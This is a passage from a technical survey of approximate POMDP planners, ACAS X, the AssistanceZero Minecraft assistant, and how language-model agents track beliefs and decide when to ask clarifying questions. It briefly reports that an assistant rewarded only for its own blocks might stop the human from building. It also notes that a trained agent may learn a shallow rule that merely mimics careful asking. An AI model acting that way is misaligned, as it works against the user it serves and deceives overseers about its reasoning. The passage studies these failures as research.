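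Worst-case results show that every efficient planner fails on some POMDPs, but the proofs use logic puzzles built to be hard. A practical problem may be much easier. The tiger problem, for example, has millions of policy trees, but a simple counter is enough to play it optimally. Dobson and colleagues note that people routinely solve practical cases of NP-hard problems because those cases have helpful structure.

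The running time above may also be of little practical use. In Golowich and colleagues' proof, the gap between the two agents' beliefs shrinks slowly, by a factor of $1 - \kappa^4/2^{40}$ per step. At $\kappa = 1/2$, the proof would require the agent to remember more than 17 trillion steps, although far fewer may be enough.

The four-cell corridor has a similar problem. For 100 steps and a total error of 0.1, Dobson and colleagues' formula gives $L = 78$. With the decoder's guesses included, there can then be up to $10^{94}$ recent histories. The corridor has only about $10^{60}$ complete histories of actions and observations, so this bound is worse than the one for exhaustive search. This bound is the better one only when the horizon is much longer.

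The hardness results rule out a general-purpose planner that is always both fast and nearly optimal, unless P = PSPACE. More computing power doesn't help much with exhaustive search. If each step multiplies the number of histories by 6, a computer that is a million times faster can search fewer than eight steps further ahead.

The difficulty of computing the best plan matters for caution because the agents that asked, waited and deferred in earlier sections were mostly optimal planners. A system that can only approximate the best plan may miss the reason to be careful. For example, a planner that looks only one test ahead would skip the doctor's two weaker tests, which are worth taking only together.

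## What do approximate planners keep and lose?

Practical planners reduce computation by simplifying the problem, and the simplification determines which kinds of caution survive. One popular method still hedges and waits, but never gives up reward to gain information. Other methods do gather information but can miss rare disasters.

### QMDP and the agent that waits forever

Littman and colleagues introduced a method called QMDP in 1995. It first solves the problem as if the agent could see the state. This gives $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting with full knowledge. The agent averages these values over its belief,

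$$Q(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\, Q(s,a)$$

and takes the action with the highest average. This is fast because the hard part is only an ordinary MDP. But it amounts to assuming that the agent is uncertain now and will know the state exactly from the next step on.

Suppose the tiger agent has a discount factor of 0.95. An agent that always knew where the tiger was would earn 10 at every step, for a total of $10/(1-0.95) = 200$. QMDP assumes the agent will be in that position from the next step, which is worth $0.95 \cdot 200 = 190$ today. Now add a free action, "wait", that does nothing and reveals nothing. At even odds, the scores are:

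| Action | Immediate reward | QMDP's score |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 190 |
| Listen | −1 | 189 |
| Open either door | −45 | 145 |

The agent waits and learns nothing, so it faces the same choice at the next step. It keeps waiting forever and earns a total reward of 0. An agent that listens until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other would expect a total reward of about 19.4.

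Without the free action, QMDP plays this game perfectly. It listens because listening is then the least penalized way to put off the decision, and it opens a door once it is more than 90% sure, which first happens at a lead of two. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) argues that planners of this kind don't take informative actions that a fully informed agent would have no use for. The tiger problem is an exception, since QMDP listens even though a fully informed agent never would. QMDP can choose an informative action, but it ignores the value of the information when choosing.

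The file assistant would have the same problem. Asking the user lowers its reward by 1, so if it could also pause without losing reward, QMDP would score pausing at 10 and asking at 9, and the assistant would never ask. However, a doctor using QMDP with one decision left would still hedge by choosing the mild drug, because QMDP averages the payoffs correctly. The doctor would also still wait for the laboratory result. It arrives the next day whatever the doctor does, so QMDP's assumption is true in that case.

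QMDP is also too optimistic. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) notes that QMDP's scores are upper bounds on the true values. In the tiger problem, the agent scores its situation at 190, when the best plan is worth about 19.4.

### Planning for selected beliefs

A point-based solver keeps track of how observations change the agent's belief, but only at a limited number of beliefs. The earliest widely used version is point-based value iteration (PBVI), which *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* describes. It works roughly as follows:

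1. Start with a few beliefs and a simple plan.
2. At each of these beliefs, consider every action. For each observation that might follow, work out the new belief and find the stored plan that would do best there.
3. Combine the best first action with those later plans, and store the result as a longer plan for that belief.
4. Add more beliefs that the agent might reach, and repeat.

An exact solver must keep every plan that is best for some belief, while PBVI keeps at most one for each belief on its list. With five beliefs, it stores at most five of the more than 14 million possible plans for a four-step tiger problem.

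The second step preserves the value of information. The solver accounts for the agent opening a different door depending on the growl it hears, so it credits listening, but not waiting, with making that choice possible. Unlike QMDP, which can overestimate the best possible value, the solver can only underestimate it or get it right, because the agent could actually follow every stored plan. The solver may lose a good plan for a belief far from any on its list.

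The choice of beliefs therefore matters a great deal. An agent that kept listening could reach any number of different beliefs about the tiger, but an optimal agent that starts at even odds opens a door once it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, so it only ever holds five. *SARSOP* (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee) concentrates on beliefs that an optimal agent would reach. The optimal policy isn't known in advance, so the solver uses its current estimate to choose beliefs, improves the estimate and repeats.

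*Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011) tests PBVI on a robot version of laser tag with 870 states. PBVI needed fewer than 100 beliefs to beat QMDP and stopped improving at about 250. One round of exact planning could have produced more than $10^{20}$ plans before discarding any. Later solvers, including SARSOP, could handle up to about 100,000 states in reasonable time. When researchers used SARSOP to plan for a robot that finds and follows a moving target, the robot made some moves to reduce its uncertainty about the target's location.

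### Searching ahead from the present

Point-based solvers prepare a policy before the agent starts. An online planner instead considers only the current belief, chooses one action, sees what happens and plans again. Silver and Veness, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, introduced a planner of this kind called POMCP. It stores its belief as a collection of sampled states and builds a tree of possible futures by running many simulations:

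1. Draw a state from the collection.
2. Choose an action. The planner prefers actions that have done well in earlier simulations but adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried.
3. Let a simulator produce the next state, the reward and an observation, and follow the branch for that observation.
4. On reaching a new part of the tree, finish the simulation with a simple default policy, then use the total reward to update the average for each action along the way.

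In the second step, the planner picks the action with the highest value of

$$\bar Q_a + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar Q_a$ is the action's average result so far, $n_a$ is the number of times the planner has tried it at this point in the tree, $N$ is the total number of tries there, and $c$ sets how much the planner explores.

POMCP needs only a simulator, not a list of all the probabilities. Silver and Veness used it on a version of Battleship with about $10^{18}$ states and a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{56}$.

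Each simulation has a definite hidden state, but the tree branches only on actions and observations. Two simulations with the tiger behind different doors stay on the same branch until a growl separates them. The planner has to choose one action for both, so it can account for the benefit of listening. A related method, hindsight optimization, finds the best plan for each simulated future separately and averages the results, which, like QMDP, assumes the agent has information it lacks.

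*DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) limits the tree by fixing the simulated futures, called scenarios, in advance. Each scenario consists of a starting state and a list of random numbers that determine every later chance event. In the Pac-Man game, with four actions and 1,024 observations, a full tree five steps deep has about $10^{18}$ branches at the bottom. With 500 scenarios, the reduced tree has at most about 500,000, because the planner includes only the observations that occur in those scenarios.

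With such a small sample, a planner could choose a plan that does well on the sampled scenarios by chance but poorly on others. DESPOT therefore penalizes a plan for each decision point, so it favors simple plans unless a more complicated one does clearly better. Ye and colleagues prove that a modest number of scenarios is enough when some simple plan is nearly optimal. Their planner has controlled the speed of a golf cart among pedestrians and was a core part of the system that won a 2015 contest for mine-detecting robots.

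### How sampling misses rare disasters

A planner that relies on samples can ignore a danger because none of its samples contain it. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2020) show this in *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* with a version of the tiger problem where the tiger is behind the right door only 1% of the time, but opening that door when the tiger is there gives a reward of −10,000.

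After one growl from the left, the chance that the tiger is on the right falls to about 0.18%, but opening the right door still has an expected reward of about −7.8. A planner that draws 500 states from this belief has a 41% chance of drawing none with the tiger on the right, in which case the planner would treat opening the right door as a certain gain of 10.

A planner that is reckless at one moment can be too timid at the next. After a second growl from the left, the chance that the tiger is on the right is about 0.03%, and opening the right-hand door has an expected value of about 6.9. But there is a 15% chance that at least one of the planner's 500 samples has the tiger on the right, and one such sample is enough to bring its estimate of the door's value below −10.

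Luo and colleagues address this with importance sampling. The planner draws dangerous states more often than they naturally occur and gives each one less weight. In the lopsided tiger problem, it drew the rare state 60% of the time instead of 1%, and gave each of those samples one sixtieth of the normal weight. The table shows average rewards on three tasks with rare dangers and one without. The planners had at most one second per move.

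| Task | POMCP | DESPOT | DESPOT with importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided tiger | −5.60 | −2.20 | 3.75 |
| Avoiding a moving obstacle | −4.19 | −1.05 | −0.44 |
| Clearing mines | −17.11 | −11.09 | −3.69 |
| Rock sampling (no rare dangers) | 15.32 | 18.37 | 18.68 |

In the tiger problem, DESPOT with importance sampling played nearly optimally using 32 scenarios, while ordinary DESPOT still fell well short of optimal play with 500.

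The planner first has to find out which states are dangerous. Luo and colleagues ran 50,000 simulations of each task beforehand and hand-picked the features that describe a state, such as the distance to the nearest mine. A disaster that never occurred in those simulations would get no extra attention.

Even when the samples include disasters, the search can still choose badly. In *Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events*, Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer (2017) tested the exploration formula above on a choice between two options. One usually loses about 30 and the other about 70, and each has a 10% chance of losing 1,000. With a value of $c$ that worked well when there were no disasters, the formula chose the better option only about 60% of the time, because a few early disasters could outweigh the usual difference between the options. A larger $c$ fixes this but wastes many tries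 when there are no disasters. Kim and colleagues suggest letting the planner learn which of two settings works better, or making extra copies of simulations that come close to a disaster.

### Collision warnings for aircraft

QMDP's weakness matters less if information keeps arriving whatever the agent does. Regulators have approved a QMDP planner for safety-critical use in ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that tell pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how ACAS X works and compares it with its predecessor, TCAS, which follows a large set of hand-written rules. TCAS projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and assumes the pilot will respond after five seconds.

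The designers of ACAS X first treat the encounter as an MDP. In the version for airliners, a state consists of the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the last instruction to the pilot and the time left until the aircraft come too close horizontally. Reducing all horizontal motion to one number keeps the problem small. A near collision has a very large penalty, while giving, strengthening or reversing an instruction has a small one.

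A computer then works backwards from the moment of possible collision, allowing for random movements by the other aircraft and for pilots who respond at different speeds. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that there may be as many as 10 million states, but the calculation takes about 10 minutes on a desktop computer. The result is a table of about 300 megabytes with a value for every action in every state.

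In flight, the system can't determine the exact state because its sensors are imperfect. Once a second it updates a set of possible states and their probabilities, averages the table's values over them and picks the action with the best average. This method, called QMDP, ignores the value of information. That probably loses little here, because new sensor readings arrive every second whatever the system tells the pilot, so it doesn't need to order a climb just to see what the other aircraft does.

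Approximate planners can still choose to wait. When the other aircraft is at nearly the same altitude but still some time away, the best action is often to give no instruction until it becomes clearer which aircraft will end up higher. An early instruction might send the pilot the wrong way and need reversing. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, this delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS, which doesn't wait in this way.

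In their simulations, an early version of ACAS X reduced collision risk by 47% compared with TCAS and gave 40% fewer alerts. But it gave 38% more alerts when aircraft were approaching parallel runways, because the designers hadn't included that procedure in the model. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, report simulated results for a later version:

| Measure | Simulated encounters | TCAS | ACAS X | Reduction |
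|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a near collision, largest set | 75 million | 0.044% | 0.036% | 17% |
| Chance of a near collision, second set | 6 million | 0.022% | 0.017% | 20% |
| Chance of a near collision, riskiest set | 100,000 | 4.1% | 1.9% | 54% |
| Alerts | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Reversed instructions | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

A near collision here means the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The 54% reduction comes from a set of encounters in which near collisions were about a hundred times as common as in the other two sets, so the smaller figures are a better guide to ordinary flying. The table compares ACAS X only with a rule-based system, so it doesn't show how close ACAS X is to an optimal planner.

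Flight tests could not have established these safety figures, because near collisions are rare and too dangerous to stage. Katz and colleagues report that the developers flew 279 scripted encounters, mainly to check the simulations and find problems. Airline pilots later flew with the system across the United States for nine months, which led to changes in its traffic alerts and in how it tracks other aircraft. The developers also spent 15 months adjusting the system between rounds of simulation. The finished system's caution depends heavily on the penalties they chose, as well as on the planning method.

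### AssistanceZero

The ACAS X table works because a few numbers describe the whole encounter. An assistant that has to infer a complicated goal can't list the possibilities in a table like this. Laidlaw and colleagues built a planner for one such assistant, which helps someone build a house in a world based on the video game Minecraft.

The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 locations, each of which is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. Only the human can see a blueprint of the house. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. Each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, which gives more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are unavailable at any one moment. Both players receive a reward of 1 for each correct placement or break and -1 for each incorrect one.

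Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed a human model, which turned the game into an assistance POMDP, and tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. PPO adjusts a policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely, but it doesn't plan ahead. It easily learned to build a house when it knew the goal, but when the goal was hidden, it learned to do almost nothing.

The assistant stops building because of how it is rewarded. If it is right about a block with probability $q$, placing it is worth $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$ on average, so it should act only when it is more than 50% sure. At the start of training it can't predict the goal at all, and nearly every block it places is wrong, so it mostly learns that building loses reward. The human's actions also change the shared reward, which makes it hard to tell what the assistant's own actions achieved. Once the assistant stops building,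 it gets little further evidence about when building would help, so it looks cautious because it has failed to learn.

PPO did slightly better when Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks and added a training signal for placing correct ones. They warn that rewarding only its own actions could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so it could do the work itself.

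Their method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that learned to play Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero's search needs to know what each move leads to and who has won. An assistant knows neither how the human will respond nor which blocks are correct, so the network has to predict both. It reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

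- a policy, which suggests promising actions;
- a value, which estimates the reward still to come;
- a prediction of the goal, as probabilities for the kind of block at each location;
- a prediction of the human's next action.

To evaluate an action, the search estimates its reward from the goal prediction, simulates what happens next using the prediction of the human's behavior, and continues from there. Since every correct block counts separately, the probabilities for each location are enough to estimate the reward for a single action. They don't include how blocks depend on one another, such as that two walls should match, so the network has to account for these dependencies each time it predicts the goal again.

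After playing a batch of games, AssistanceZero trains the policy to imitate the choices that the search made, and trains the other three outputs on what actually happened. An additional term keeps the goal predictions from drifting toward the houses it has seen most recently. It then plays more games with the improved network. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants over 1,000 games with houses that were not in the training data:

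| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the human | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, without search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when it followed its trained policy without searching. Search was useful during training, but by the end the network had learned what it could from it. An agent can therefore behave like a planner without planning when it acts.

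### The human model behind the assistant

These results use a simulated human, and the assistant can only be as good as its predictions of real ones. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses, in 18 sessions, and compared eight human models with them. Four show the main differences (a lower prediction error is better):

| Human model | Error in predicting people who build alone | House completed after 10 minutes |
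|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of all the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The first two models, which pursue the goal almost perfectly, build much faster than people do and predict people's actions badly. Imitation predicts individual actions well, but small errors accumulate and the model falls behind. Models that combine imitation with search match people most closely overall, and assistants trained with them generally also worked best with the other simulated humans. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore used the combined model to train the assistant for their study with real people.

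With this simulated human, AssistanceZero reduced the number of blocks the human had to place or break from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper reduced it only to 241. Its training resembles the first stage of training a chatbot. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test full RLHF, which is hard to apply here because a single step to the left or right is difficult to judge by itself.

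In the human study, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice build, they worked alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order. They rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert human 4.0, and needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were particularly impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For instance, if it had built the walls too high and someone broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would remove the rest.

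The assistant learns only by watching because the game doesn't let it ask questions. Most mistakes are small and easy to undo, since a wrong block loses 1 point and either player can break it. The study is good evidence that an approximate planner can act sensibly while unsure of a very complicated goal and can accept correction. It doesn't test whether such a planner would give up reward to get an answer or notice a rare disaster in time.

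## Do language-model agents behave like belief-space planners?

AssistanceZero could plan because its designers gave it a grid of blocks, a scoring rule and a simulated human. For a language model that edits files or shops for someone, nobody has specified the possible states, the user's possible goals, a prior over those goals, or an observation model giving the probability that a user with a certain goal would type a certain sentence. Existing solvers for POMDPs and assistance games don't work on goals and conversations in natural language, as Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) note in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, and more computing power wouldn't change that.

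A language-model agent has a policy, shaped by training, that turns the text so far into more text. A belief-space planner takes the same action after any two histories that lead to the same belief. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) point out in *Belief-State Engine* that a language model may respond differently to those histories because they are different texts. The model keeps no running probabilities outside the text, so it has to recover them every time it acts.

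### What training leaves open

Rohin Shah, who led the work on the benefits of assistance described earlier, regards assistance games as a good account of what people want from an AI, but doubts that they show how to build one with deep learning. Training searches for a program that scores well, and that program then makes the AI's decisions. For the AI to have the safety benefits of an assistance game, the program would have to be uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behavior. But training constrains only what the program does on the training inputs. Many programs do equally well on those inputs, and only some of them reason about goals this way.

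Suppose developers reward a coding agent for asking before it deletes files. The agent could learn to weigh what the user probably wants against the harm of a mistake, or it could learn to ask whenever a command contains the word "delete". Both strategies produce the same behavior in training, but only the first would make the agent ask before overwriting a file.

The argument doesn't say which program training will find. That is partly an empirical question, and researchers have looked for beliefs inside trained networks.

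### Beliefs inside transformers

In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to predict symbols from a hidden Markov model. Such a model has a hidden state that changes at random and influences each symbol, much like a POMDP without actions. The best possible predictor keeps a belief over the hidden state. The researchers could recover this belief from the networks' internal activations with a simple linear formula, although they had trained the networks only to predict the next symbol.

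Those networks had been trained on nothing else. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six ordinary open models by giving them 20,000 letters from each of 40 such processes. Linear formulas recovered the correct beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.99 (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average). The models also used this information. Inserting an unrelated belief into the relevant part of the activations made their predictions much worse, while inserting a suitable one did little harm.

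Their predictions were still well short of ideal. They took 5,000 to 10,000 letters to stabilize, and the main model then typically did about as well as a predictor that uses only the last four or so letters. Balcells and colleagues conclude that the output doesn't fully use the information in the activations.

Strings of letters are also much simpler than ordinary text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write normal-looking prose while pushing its activations in one of eight directions, with the direction changing according to a known random rule. A small transformer trained on this prose tracked the hidden direction with an $R^2$ of 0.49. Its activations identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer and 12.5% for random guessing. Researchers can't easily make this comparison for naturally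 written text because nobody has labeled the hidden facts (*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026).

Transformers may also cope with the huge number of possible beliefs by storing beliefs about different facts separately. A full belief over 20 yes-or-no preferences needs more than a million probabilities, but 20 are enough if the preferences are independent. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on the joint behavior of two simulated agents that responded to each other. The networks kept a separate belief about each agent, and the researchers could change one without disturbing the other. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that networks start with separate beliefs even when the hidden facts are connected, and lose some accuracy until further training corrects this.

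So training can produce a program that tracks probabilities without anyone programming it to do so. This doesn't answer Shah's argument, because the beliefs in these experiments are about what produced the text. A network could hold an accurate belief about what its user wants and still not act on it.

### From belief to action

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, looked for this kind of failure in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. It had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid that it could see completely. The researchers estimated the model's belief about its situation from its activations, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each state. They then measured how much expected value it lost by not choosing the best action under its own belief:

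$$R = \max_{a'} E_{s \sim \hat q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - E_{s \sim \hat q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

Here $\hat q$ is the estimated belief, $a$ is the action the model took, $T(s,a)$ is the state reached by taking $a$ in $s$, and $g$ is the inferred value of a state. A belief-space planner that looked one step ahead with these values would have a gap of zero.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 when it could reason first. Reasoning brought its actions closer to its beliefs but didn't make the beliefs more accurate. Its activations indicated a position within one square of its true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning, but only 60.8% afterwards. The model usually settled on an action about halfway through its reasoning. Its preferred action changed 682 times during reasoning, but only 14 of those changes coincided with any of its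 answers about the current situation becoming right or wrong. In three examples, the model correctly reported a wall in its path and then walked into it.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The inferred values predicted only 45% of the model's choices after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing. If the values are wrong, even a perfectly consistent agent would appear to have a gap. The cases with the wall don't have this problem, but there are only three. The study also covers only one fairly small model. Nothing is hidden in the world where the model acts, so the study doesn't test whether it would give something up for information.

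### When the request is unclear

Testing whether language-model agents behave like belief-space planners requires a user whose wishes the agent has to find out. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) built such a test from existing benchmarks for shopping, professional work and coding. The hidden state includes the exact task and how much of it the user has expressed. A language model plays the user and opens with a vague request, such as "I need something to keep him busy" when the task is to buy a particular toy excavator. The assistant can talk with the user for up to 15 turns and decides when to stop talking and start work. After each turn, in a separate conversation, it ranks 15 candidate tasks, one of which is correct.

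Dai and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several sizes of Qwen3.5, with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models. The table shows how often the correct task was at the top of the model's list when it committed:

| Task | Average of 14 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 22% | 54% |
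| Professional work | 28% | 40% |
| Coding | 32% | 61% |

Random guessing would succeed about 7% of the time. All 14 models did about equally well when told exactly what to buy, so the low scores in shopping don't come from an inability to shop.

On an easier version of the shopping task, with more detailed opening requests and only five products, people playing the assistant got 48% correct. On the same items, the median model got about 25% and the best model got 37%. With 50 human sessions, people's lead over the median model is fairly secure, but their lead over the best model could be chance.

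The difference came from how people asked questions. When the models guessed the task from conversations that people had conducted, their median score rose to 49.5%, so they could interpret the answers well enough but hadn't obtained them in their own conversations.

Models also differed greatly in when they stopped asking, and each stopped at about the same point in all three areas. GPT-5.4 committed after one or two turns, the Claude and Gemini models after about four to six, and the smallest Qwen model after six to nine. An optimal planner's timing would depend on the problem, just as the tiger agent listens longer when its hearing is worse. Dai and colleagues' scoring deducts 0.02 per turn and adds about 0.11 for each place the correct task moves up the list, so another question is worthwhile if it has at least a 19% chance of moving the task up one place. By that standard, stopping after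 one turn makes sense only if the next question would be nearly useless. Taking more turns did not ensure accuracy, however. The smallest Qwen model was among the slowest to commit and got only 16% right in shopping.

Dai and colleagues then trained that model on the shopping task in two ways, by imitation and by reinforcement learning with a similar score as the reward:

| | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
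|---|---|---|---|
| Correct task | 15.2% | 19.6% | 23.6% |
| Wrong and confident | 53.0% | 30.9% | 18.8% |
| Wrong and uncertain | 32.0% | 49.5% | 57.5% |
| Average turns | 8.9 | 7.2 | 7.9 |

Training mostly made the model less confident when it was wrong. That is an improvement, since an agent that knows it is unsure can ask or hedge. But after reinforcement learning, the model still started work more than half the time while wrong and uncertain, usually with several turns left. The researchers trained only one model on one kind of task, so the results don't show whether the habit would carry over to other tasks, which Shah's argument puts in doubt.

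### Calculating whether to ask

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues take a different approach. Their method, REVOIR, leaves the language model's training alone and makes it carry out the decision-theoretic calculation explicitly:

1. The model writes several hypotheses about what the user wants, in plain language, and scores how well each fits the conversation. These weighted hypotheses (or "particles") are the belief.
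2. It proposes some actions and estimates how good each would be under each hypothesis.
3. It proposes some questions, imagines how a user with each goal would answer, updates the belief for each answer and estimates how well it could then act.
4. It subtracts the burden of each message on the user, and asks only if the best question is worth more than the best action.

The file assistant made the same comparison when choosing between deleting, archiving and asking. The calculation can also include corrections after the assistant acts. Suppose a user wants a letter, and there is a 70% chance that they want it to be formal. The right letter is worth 10, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 1. If the first draft is final, writing a formal letter is worth 7 on average and asking first is worth 9, so the assistant should ask. If the user can correct a wrong draft, and doing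 so subtracts 2, writing a formal letter immediately is worth $0.7 \cdot 10 + 0.3 \cdot 8 = 9.4$, so the assistant should write it without asking.

The researchers tested REVOIR on simulated household tasks, such as making an omelet for someone with unstated preferences about milk or the order of serving. With Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, it satisfied 59% of preferences for types of user it had seen examples of and 56% for new types. A version of the model fine-tuned to ask good questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked. Without any examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50% of preferences, roughly the same as that assistant, while asking one eleventh as many questions.

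On a second task, answering ambiguous questions, the researchers also let GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer before each step, without telling it how to decide whether to ask for clarification. Above the "low" reasoning setting, the model asked for very few clarifications, and its answers improved little and unevenly. The researchers suggest that it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer to the question as it had understood it. When users could correct wrong answers, REVOIR with a smaller Llama model relied on those corrections and needed fewer clarifications in total, while the other methods needed more.

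REVOIR is still far from an exact planner. It looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a pair of questions that are useful only together. It keeps only a few hypotheses, and if none is close to the truth, it has the same problem as any agent with a misspecified prior. The language model also supplies the probabilities, the imagined answers and the estimates of value, so mistakes in any of them can distort the decision. All the users were simulated, although REVOIR's internal model of the user differed from the simulator.

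### Uncertainty is not enough

Other methods aim to reduce uncertainty and leave out what it is worth. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, train a small model to ask questions on behalf of an agent that uses tools. The reward is the rise in the probability that the model gives to the user's true goal:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(G^* \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G^* \mid x)\Big]$$

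where $G^*$ is the goal written as $L$ tokens (words or parts of words), $x$ is the conversation so far, $Q$ the question and $A$ the answer. Not asking earns zero. Across five different agents, the method raised the success rate by 3.7% and added only 0.3 steps on average. In one comparison, the untrained questioner had asked 4.2 questions per task and slightly lowered the agent's success, while the trained one asked 1.3 and raised it. A version trained to ask questions that another model judged to be good did worse than not asking at all.

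Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, observes that a single confidence score mixes up two situations. An agent may be unsure because many products look alike, or because the user asked for "a shirt" without giving a size. It should ask the user a question only in the second case. Matsnev prompts the model for two numbers, its confidence in the action and its uncertainty about the request, and the agent asks when this uncertainty passes a threshold. In a household benchmark where half the requests left something out, this improved the F1 score, which combines asking when needed and not asking otherwise, by 73% over a single confidence score, averaged over five models.

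Neither method accounts for the stakes. The file assistant is as uncertain when there is a 5% chance that the user wants deletion as when there is a 95% chance. But it should archive without asking at 5% and ask at 95%, because a mistaken deletion does far more harm than a mistaken archiving, so no threshold on uncertainty alone can get both cases right. A version of REVOIR that maximizes information instead of value gave answers about as good as the original's, but with GPT-5.4-mini, it and a method based on an uncertainty threshold asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as the original.

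An agent can also lose its uncertainty between steps. *Belief Memory* (2026) criticizes systems that store a guess about the user as fact and rely on it in later steps. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) keeps a written list of claims, each with a phrase for how likely it is, and trains the part that updates the list together with the part that acts.

### Giving the belief or the planning to other software

A designer who can write down the POMDP can use ordinary software to track the belief instead of relying on the language model. Chattopadhayay and Halder's Belief-State Engine updates the belief by Bayes' rule and shows the language model only the resulting probabilities. They tested it on the tiger problem with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Without the engine, GPT-4o opened a door after the first growl in all 40 games, found the prize in 80% of them and scored −12 on average. Having it summarize its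 beliefs in words made no difference. With the engine's exact probabilities, it listened an average of 1.45 more times after the first growl and found the prize in 95% of games. That is close to the standard rule of listening until one door has two more growls than the other, which takes about 1.7 more listens after the first and succeeds 97% of the time.

In this case, GPT-4o could choose sensibly once it had the right belief, but this may not extend to harder problems. In a simulated computer network with 64 possible states, the differences in reward were too small to show which method was better. The engine gives the language model the same input for histories that lead to the same belief, but it doesn't guarantee that the model picks the best action.

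*LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (Curtis, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the POMDP and a conventional planner to solve it. The language model writes short programs for the starting state, the transitions, the observations and the rewards. It starts from ten human demonstrations and revises any program that rules out something that happened. On the tiger problem, a rock-sampling problem and five small grid worlds, this method did at least as well as asking the language model directly for each action, which often left the agent going in circles. The method also worked on a real robot searching for an apple.

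The planner inherits any errors in these programs. A version that learned only from the demonstrations walked into lava, because no demonstration had shown that lava was deadly. The check for impossible events also doesn't test whether the probabilities are right. A program that made the tiger agent's hearing 65% accurate instead of 85% would still pass, and the agent would then wait for a lead of five growls instead of two. The method also requires someone to define what a state looks like and to reveal the hidden states after each attempt.

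Zhao, McClinton and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing*, use a model that interprets images to mark each relevant fact as true, false or unknown. If a robot has to throw away the empty cups and whether a cup is empty is marked unknown, the planner makes the robot look inside first. The robot looks because its goal requires that fact, so the planner doesn't have to estimate how useful the information would be. But "unknown" covers both a 51% and a 97% chance that a cup is empty, so the robot can't skip the check when the cup is very likely empty.

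These hybrids keep more of the theory than a language model acting alone, but they work only where someone can say in advance what kinds of facts matter. That is often possible for a robot with a limited set of tasks, but much less often for a general assistant.

### What developers ask for

Developers of general assistants mostly describe the behavior they want in words and train toward it. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models calls for special caution before potentially destructive actions, and says that stopping for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay at that point. It also encourages Claude to limit such delays, for instance by making its choices easy to reverse and continuing to work while it waits. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models to weigh the risk of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking a question, and to be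 careful about side effects, especially irreversible ones.

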